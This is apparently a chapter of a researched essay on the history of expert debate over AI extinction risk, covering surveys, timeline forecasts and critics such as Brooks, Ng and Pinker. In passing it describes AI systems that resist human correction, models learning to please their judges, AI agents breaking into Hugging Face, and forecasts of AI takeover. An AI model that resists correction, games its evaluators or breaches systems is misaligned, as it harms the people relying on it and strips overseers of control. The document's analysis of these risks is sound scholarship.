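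Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, doubted that AI researchers can see far ahead in their own field. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he wrote that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems such as Siri, not at long-term forecasting, where their record is mixed at best. He cited an analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts, in which models and trend analyses tended to do better than expert opinion. But he admitted that such methods don't help much in estimating when general AI will arrive, because it also depends on breakthroughs in algorithms, whose timing nobody can predict.

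### The protest against Warwick's Christmas Lectures

The Royal Institution in London chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for young people in December 2000. Michael Faraday had started the series in 1825, and some scientists were shocked to see Warwick follow him. Some of them called Warwick a "buffoon", according to a profile in Times Higher Education.

The committee of Britain's oldest and largest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, protested in print on 21 December. Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on its behalf and coined "computologers" for people who use computer science to predict the future, as astrologers use astronomy. The committee worried most that the lectures would lend credence to Warwick's predictions in front of children. Colton did not expect Warwick to tell the children that robots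 would enslave them by their 50s, but said Warwick had often made that claim elsewhere.

Colton also accused Warwick of seeking publicity. Warwick had called himself a cyborg after a doctor put a chip under his skin, but Colton said a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect "unless he intended to walk around naked". Colton thought the stunt trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. He insisted that the committee did not want to silence Warwick, only to tell the public that most AI researchers disagreed with him.

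The committee did not dispute Warwick's qualifications. He had a doctorate in computing from Imperial College London, had become a professor at 32 and had written more than 300 research papers. Colton objected that Warwick could not speak for the field because his opinions were "far removed from the majority view in AI". That is a fair reason to introduce him to an audience as a dissenter, but it does not show that he was wrong, and defining experts as people who agree with the majority would rule out any dissent by experts.

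Colton also offered no evidence of what the majority thought. In 1972, the Scottish AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his brief report. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs thought it negligible. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". The poll was small and nearly 30 years old by the time of the protest, but it does not show a field united against the idea.

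To discourage people like Warwick, the society had a policy of avoiding predictions about the long-term future of AI. Its members would instead go on automating tasks such as proving theorems, finding protein structures and beating chess grandmasters. This was modest and may have been wise for researchers whose predecessors had promised too much. But it meant that anyone curious about the long term heard only from those willing to talk about it. The policy also fits badly with the committee's claim about the majority, since rejecting Warwick's forecast is itself a view about the long term.

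The committee applied its standard to both sides. Colton also named Penrose as a computologer, because Penrose predicted that computers would never be intelligent and argued for this using ill-defined words such as "understanding".

### Outside commentators and government policy

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of science and technology, made the fullest academic version of the objection in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019). Galanos put the public warnings of 2014 to 2018 in chronological order and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called the speakers "expanding experts", meaning people who carry authority earned in one field into another. The study found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended that governments include them when making policy.

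In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge". In a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos also counts Gates and Tegmark among those who made such warnings, and notes that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking.

These citations show that officials had heard of Hawking's warning, but not that it changed the rules they wrote. According to Galanos's thesis, governments came to treat AI as a narrow technical field with little or no connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. If so, fear of superintelligence had little influence on the policies that followed.

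Russell does not fit Galanos's description of the debate. When he signed the May 2014 article with Hawking, he was a textbook author who had worked on AI for decades. Turing, Wiener and Good were pioneers of the technology. It would be more accurate to say that newspapers preferred famous names than that experts were silent. Hawking's fame explains why people heard the argument about goals, but Russell and Wiener did more to develop it.

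The objection that Hawking never worked in AI research applies equally to critics of the warnings such as Pinker, a psychologist, and Searle, a philosopher. Searle could reasonably have answered that whether a machine can be conscious is a philosophical question, and that he had spent much of his career on it. By the same reasoning, a philosopher such as Bostrom may also be qualified to discuss what follows from giving a machine a goal.

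For Galanos, AI specialists are the people who do the daily technical work, such as writing code and adjusting software. They know best what a system can do this year, but programming gives nobody special insight into whether a society would notice a bad objective in time. In *Experts, knowledge, and the contested making of global AI governance*, Schopmans (2026) describes groups of experts, from computer scientists to campaigners, competing to define what AI is and what problems it causes. They were therefore also arguing about who counted as an expert.

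Specialists also have their own interests. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They worried that hype would damage their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted they often had to exaggerate a little to win funding.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had already discussed AI's long-term future among themselves. In 2008 Horvitz, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field, set up a panel to consider it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, including Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, but not Russell. After some months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of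 genetic engineering.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They thought the public, futurists and science fiction writers dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked nearer problems. They suggested telling people how unlikely those outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But they also wanted more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that others could study how likely one was.

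Another group on the panel considered nearer-term dangers. It imagined viruses and other malicious software that could learn about a person over a long period and then act in secret. The group urged researchers to prepare defences before criminals tried this.

The panel is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, although its members were not a random sample and Horvitz and Selman did not report how many held each opinion. They also wrote that AI scientists were open about finding the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which helps explain why those scientists felt comfortable.

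In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2008–09 the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist to the panel. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Neural networks were largely responsible for this progress. Selman added that researchers in the field had not expected this success and that many had moved away from neural networks.

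### Müller and Bostrom's survey

A panel cannot show how opinion divides across a whole field. In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking 50 years of AI research asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had attended, ran a more systematic survey with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013.

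Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is close to "artificial general intelligence", but they avoided such terms, which some researchers disliked. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine like this. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, meaning an "existential catastrophe".

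| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of "on balance bad" | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
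| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The best-known result of Müller and Bostrom's survey is that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Respondents from the Oxford conferences were committed to building general AI and were the most worried about catastrophe. In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos said that Bostrom's book relied on data that was suspect as evidence of expert opinion.

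The criticism that respondents were outsiders is fair for the full sample but not for the most-cited authors. On average, they gave a 21% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, including an 8% chance of an extremely bad one. Only 29 of them replied, so the exact figures mean little. Still, few people would fly in a new aircraft if 29 leading engineers gave it an average 8% chance of killing everyone on board.

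### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

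- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity, and *MIT Technology Review* published his article with a subtitle to that effect.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked his most-cited authors about harm, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

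Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, since an expert can think a danger distant and still think it serious. Bostrom himself thought the experts in his survey had given too little weight to late dates. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference that experts who thought the danger distant did not think it serious.

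His data are still useful. A quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come, which made the group much more sceptical than respondents to most later surveys. But three-quarters expected it eventually, so even in this distinguished group, most did not regard the subject of the warnings as fantasy.

### The surveys led by Katja Grace

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys. She and John Salvatier ran the first one in 2016 with Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They contacted researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions, and in 2023 Grace expanded the survey to researchers from six conferences and journals.

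In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of machines that do every task better | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
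| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The researchers asked different people different versions of the question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 people answered one version in 2023, estimating the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5% and their average 16.2%. The average is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across all versions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

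In 2023, 68% of respondents nevertheless thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many were therefore both hopeful and fearful, and newspapers that divided scientists into two camps overlooked them.

Opinion had also moved on the intelligence explosion. The AAAI panel had been sceptical of it in 2009. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues described the argument that AI would speed up its own improvement until technology advanced more than ten times as fast, and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was about 50% each time. However, the typical respondent gave only a 20% chance of such a change within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

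### How far to trust the surveys

A low response rate can distort a survey if worried people are more likely to answer. Grace answered this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 15% of those invited took part, but the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", most respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

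This is strong evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about the question give the same number as the whole group, 5% may partly be what careful people say when they have no idea.

The forecast dates give more reason for caution, because they varied with how the question was asked. In 2023 some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two should happen at about the same time, yet respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The typical answer was also 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a year, but implied a date 34 years away when they named a year and asked for a probability.

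The forecasts could also shift suddenly, which suggests they were never very firm. The year by which respondents gave machines even odds of doing every task better than people barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it moved 13 years earlier in the next year's survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT. Of the 32 single tasks that both of the later surveys covered, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11.

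The surveys are therefore weak evidence about when general AI will arrive or how likely it is to kill everyone, but much better evidence that some people who worked in AI were worried. Grace gave this as one of her main reasons for publishing such guesses. People had often said that nobody in the field feared for human survival, which would have been very reassuring if true.

It is less clear why researchers disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports a survey in which many AI experts knew little about the main ideas of AI safety research, and those who knew the least were the least worried. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn them, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

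### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

Until 2023, critics could say that the most celebrated builders of modern AI had not joined the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. All three had signed the letter of January 2015, but it committed them to very little.

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Hinton left Google that spring so he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His reasons concerned what the new systems could already do, which his experience equipped him to judge.

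On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed keeping it that short. More than 100 AI professors signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Horvitz and Selman signed too, 14 years after their panel recommended reassuring the public, as did Norvig, who in 2015 had disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. None of them had to give a probability or a date, so their signatures show only that they took the risk seriously.

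LeCun, by then chief scientist at Meta, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" in an article excerpted by The Living Library. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, thought discussing them was an absurd use of time. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for the danger than there had been in 1950.

Critics could no longer say that the people giving the warnings knew nothing about AI, so some questioned their motives instead. AI companies might benefit if the public thought their products were immensely powerful, or if new rules kept out competitors. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, criticised people who warned about AI after investing billions of dollars in it. Like the objection from authority, this objection is a good reason to be cautious about a chief executive's claims,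 but it does not refute the executive's argument. It is also less convincing against Hinton, who had just resigned from one of those companies.

The three prizewinners had won the same award for the same work and still disagreed. Members of the public who wanted to defer to the experts now had to choose between them first, and the only sensible way to choose was to look at their reasons.

The disagreement continues in 2026, now mainly among people who know the technology well. In March, Krueger published an article in *Fortune* titled *Rogue AI is already here*, and the public warnings in September came from current and former Anthropic employees. Researchers as a group are probably much less alarmed than the people who go to hear about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on extinction risk from AI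 put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average before the speakers began. The comparable figure from AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. The paper's explanations for the gap include the different wording, the rapid progress of AI between the two surveys, and the kind of person who attends such an event.

Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she was still describing its results as coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared the forecasts of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The typical expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the typical superforecaster by 2028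 and the typical member of the public by 2037. This reversed the pattern in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which the public expected faster progress than the experts did.

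## The objection that it was too early to worry

The surveyed researchers disagreed by decades about when general AI would arrive. Several prominent critics of the warnings were more certain. They thought it was so distant that worrying about it was a waste of time, even if it might one day be dangerous. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. General AI is very far off.
2. A distant danger needs no work now.
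3. Engineers will add safeguards as machines improve.

Brooks argued mostly that general AI was far off, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng that starting work on safety early was futile. Pinker's argument was mostly about safeguards. Each claim needs its own evidence, because general AI could be a century away and still take longer than that to make safe, or it could be close and easy to make safe.

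### Why general AI looked distant

Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Three weeks before the BBC's interview with Hawking, he published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay in which he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had mistaken real progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, for progress towards machines with intentions.

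He pointed to what machines could not do. A program could recognise cats in pictures but could not tell that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. A Roomba could find its way around rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it was clean, but it treated a person like any other obstacle and had no concept of a house. After twenty years of collecting statements of common sense, one project had produced a system that still lacked even a simple understanding of the world.

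Brooks also attacked the idea that faster computers would solve the problem. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, he wrote, but engineers had only very recently got one to land on a branch as birds do. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had helped a little, but mostly researchers had needed to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. He expected a machine that understood the world to need much harder innovations than that, and probably centuries of work. He thought that if researchers were "spectacularly lucky", they would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

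Brooks's argument is a good answer to anyone who, like Moravec, predicted intelligent machines mainly from the growth of computing power. But the history of flight also counts against Brooks. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya. Aircraft became dangerous about a century before they could perch, because a machine does not need all of an animal's skills to do damage.

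Motherboard called the essay an excellent case against fear-mongering. Ng made the same case in February 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to do anything useful about either and was more concerned about jobs.

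The interviewer asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years. Ng did not answer directly, but said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed out that translation programs had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated far worse than people. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

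Ng was right that new ideas were needed, but he could infer little from that about how long they would take. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new design for neural networks that they first tested on translation. Today's language models are based on it. They still need far more text than a child does, so the difference Ng noticed is real, but it did not prevent machines from becoming good at language.

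Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but doubted that anyone would ever have a lasting economic reason to build one. The inventors of the car, he wrote, did not need to copy the horse. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and said human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". The economic part of his argument has failed. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several openly say they are trying to build general AI.

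### The 95 predictions

Some research supports Pinker's joke about the date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of those 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.

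The predicted dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, chosen in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. The idea that human-level AI is "always" about 20 years away therefore fits only about a third of the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

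Armstrong and Sotala explained why experts might be bad at predicting general AI. People become good forecasters when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting general AI had ever had that feedback. Forecasters are also much better at estimating how long routine work will take than when someone will have a new idea. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that depends on new ideas, and noted that its age suggested a proof was probably not close. The proof came 14 years later. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude, and the original version had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

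The study's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used seemed to record whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

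| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. People trying to build general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more about it or because optimists choose that kind of work. Each group is small, so the percentages are rough.

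Armstrong and Sotala had also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the whole set, found them similar, and inferred that recent predictions were probably just as bad. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identified a selection bias in this comparison. A prediction made in 1990 for the year 2060 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures had to come from people who gave early dates. Even without this bias, similarity to failed predictions would prove little about whether recent ones are wrong. If forecasters in every decade say AI is 20 years away, the last of them will be right even though their forecasts look like the earlier failures.

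### What follows from not knowing

Brooks cited the 95 predictions in his essay before anyone had found the error. He thought they showed that "no one knows, they just guess". In the next paragraph he gave his own forecast about the lizard.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes a comment in which Kaj Sotala, Armstrong's co-author, pointed out the contradiction. If nobody knows when human-level AI will come, he wrote, then "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction". It might come soon or take a very long time.

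Grace's correction does not affect Sotala's reply, which does not depend on the comparison between experts and others. Past forecasters' failures are a reason to distrust someone who promises general AI in 20 years, but ruling it out for centuries would require knowing what was missing and how long each missing part would take. MIRI compared this to the position of a well-informed person in 1850, 53 years before anyone built a working flying machine, who knew of many failed attempts. That person could reasonably have doubted that anyone would succeed within 60 years, but could not have known that success was centuries away.

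Brooks could have answered that he was relying on his own experience as well as other people's failures, since he had built robots for decades and knew how little the robots understood. That experience justified doubting a date such as 2020, but it gave him little basis for predicting what thousands of other researchers would discover over the following 300 years.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's reply on the Edge website, *Of myths and moonshine*, took its title from a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. Russell wrote that the idea that proves an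 expert's dismissal wrong can come within hours, not the centuries that Brooks suggested.

Szilard had only an idea, though, and did not know which element would work. Physicists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's dismissal, which is still a very short time compared with centuries.

This case shows that a technology can be close even when the leading authority in the field says it is out of reach. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Russell picked the case for its outcome. Pinker admitted that experts had comically dismissed inventions that soon arrived, but he also gave examples of the opposite error, including predictions of nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars. To find out which error is more common, someone would have to collect all the confident predictions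 of a period and count the errors of each kind.

Nuclear power may also be an unusually favourable example. Physicists already knew that atoms contained enormous energy and needed a way to release it, whereas Brooks believed that general AI would require many separate discoveries rather than a single brilliant idea. Russell needed to argue only that the possibility was greater than infinitesimal, and he did not argue for a date.

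### Whether preparation could wait

Another reply is that even if general AI is distant, the time left matters only in comparison with the time needed to make it safe. In MIRI's example, if general AI is 200 years away but safe general AI is 250 years away, the long wait is not reassuring, because the unsafe kind will come first.

Suppose that in 2015 someone gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2030, a 30% chance of arriving in 2055 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2115. The average of these dates, weighted by probability, is 2080, which is 65 years away. The next table gives the chance that general AI arrives before the safety work is finished.

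| Work begins | If the work takes 10 years | If the work takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0% | 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |

If the work takes 30 years, waiting until 2030 to start raises the chance of being unprepared from 20% to 50%. So even someone who expects general AI to be two generations away can have a good reason to start at once. The argument fails only if the work is quick or if general AI is almost certain not to arrive early, and the critics who called it distant had not shown either.

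The table leaves out the possibility that early work is useless, which was Ng's main point. Until researchers know how a machine will work, they may spend years on safety methods that do not fit it. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a 2014 forum discussion of the essay, one commenter thought that safety research was "probably mostly premature". Another replied that much of the work, though not all, would have to wait until it was clearer which approaches were promising.

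The second commenter was right, because researchers found something useful to do within about two years of Ng's interview. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, published a method for training a machine on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, which they had tested on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. The method did not solve the problem of misspecified objectives, since a machine can learn to please the judges instead of doing what they want.

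His comparison also makes the danger seem to develop more slowly than it might. A colony on Mars would take generations to become overcrowded, and everybody there would notice. A better comparison, which Russell suggested in *Human Compatible*, is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

### Safeguards added along the way

Pinker thought it "bizarre" to suppose that engineers would not build in safeguards as they went along. He believed they would need no new moral philosophy, only the common sense that people already apply to cars, table saws and food processors. A machine that pursued one goal at the expense of human safety could be a problem, he argued, only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. Because progress was slow, he expected plenty of time to learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver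 at every stage".

Cars became safer through this kind of learning, as engineers studied crashes and improved the designs. But American manufacturers had been mass-producing cars for about 60 years when federal law first required seat belts in new ones, in 1968, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the meantime. Societies can learn this way because each crash kills only a few people and leaves everyone else free to change the design. The warnings were about a machine that might prevent people from correcting it, in which case they could lose the chance to fix it after the first serious accident.

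Safeguards also tend to come late for commercial reasons. MIRI quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher as saying that researchers have little interest in securing a new capability until someone has shown it is possible. Companies tend to invest less in security because it only makes a product work as it should, while a new capability can bring in money.

Pinker was partly right about what would happen. AI companies released their systems step by step, and they test each model and add safeguards. Those safeguards have not been reliable, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Pinker could call this useful feedback, since people survived the failure and can learn from it. But if agents improve faster than developers can correct such failures, developers will have less time to learn from the next one.

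*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cited a report that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, had warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. Hassabis also argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". These two positions are hard to reconcile if the technology is moving as fast as he thinks.

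### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

The critics' forecasts of 2014 and 2015 now look much too slow.

| Speaker | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks (2014) | At best, AI with the intentionality of a lizard by 2044 | AI agents plan and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| Ng (2015) | AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years | Ng expects general AI in decades |
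| Pinker (2015) | Progress is slow, and human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away | Two founders of DeepMind expect general AI within about three years |

Brooks's forecast is hard to score exactly, because nobody has a test for whether an AI has the intentionality of a lizard. But he expected the AI of the 2040s to have no serious awareness of people, and by 2026 AI models could discuss a person's plans and feelings at length. He did better on robots, his own speciality. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the AI100 study, a long-running review of the field, still listed AI that works in a physical body as one of the great unsolved challenges. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, which showed that he was wrong to assume a machine would need a robot's skills before it could be dangerous.

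Ng repeated the comparison with Mars in 2017, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported that by February 2026 he was saying general AI was decades away. He defined it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive. His "hundreds of years" referred to AI turning evil, so the two statements are not quite about the same thing. Still, the comparison with Mars is much weaker for a danger that may be decades away.

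Pinker meant his 15 to 25 years as mockery. Counted from 2015, they run from 2030 to 2040, which many people who build AI would now call late. In November 2026 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, raised his estimate of the chance of general AI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Hassabis told an interviewer in October that he expected general AI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His definition is demanding, requiring a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

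These are forecasts, and both men lead research at a company that sells AI. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) noted that Hassabis had admitted using some urgent language to get governments and the public to pay attention. In April he had listed what AI still needed, including the ability to keep learning from new experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning. If any of these requires a new idea, his date could slip, as earlier forecasters' dates did.

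For decades the expected date for general AI moved back by about a year every year, so it stayed 20 years away. Hassabis's estimate has instead moved earlier. In December 2025 he thought general AI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 at the earliest, and ten months later he expected it in 2028 or 2029.

The people who gave the warnings, including Warwick, also made bad forecasts, usually by expecting advances too soon. But preparing too soon wastes some money and effort, while preparing too late may leave no chance to put things right.

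### Being wrong about speed and being wrong about danger

AI has progressed faster than Brooks, Ng and Pinker expected. This removes their reason for putting off the question of whether AI will destroy humanity, though it does not show that it will. Pinker also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and the strength of that argument does not depend on when general AI arrives.

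People can combine almost any view of when human-level AI will arrive with any view of how dangerous it will be. Moravec expected robots to replace humanity within decades and was content with that. Bostrom took the danger very seriously but thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist by 2075, or even 2100. Brooks assumed that anyone worried must think malevolent machines were close, so his essay did not answer Bostrom.

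The same disagreement exists among people who now expect rapid progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described several forecasters bringing their dates forward in November 2026. Christiano went furthest, warning that AI might take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superintelligence able to automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He wrote that a good plan must not need more time than that, but must also work if the machines come later.

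Estimates of the danger itself are even less settled. Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, said only that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

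## The objection that machines have no real desires

Brooks, Ng and Pinker thought AI was progressing too slowly to be worth worrying about yet. In October 2014 the philosopher John Searle argued that superintelligent computers would never set out to destroy humanity, because a computer cannot want anything. His argument, if correct, applies however soon general AI arrives.

### Felt desires, evolved drives and functional goals

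People use words such as "want" and "desire" for at least three different things:

- A felt desire is wanting something in the conscious sense, with an experience of wanting, as when a thirsty person longs for water.
- An evolved drive is a motive, such as self-preservation or dominance, that natural selection built into animals.
- A functional goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, whether or not it feels anything.

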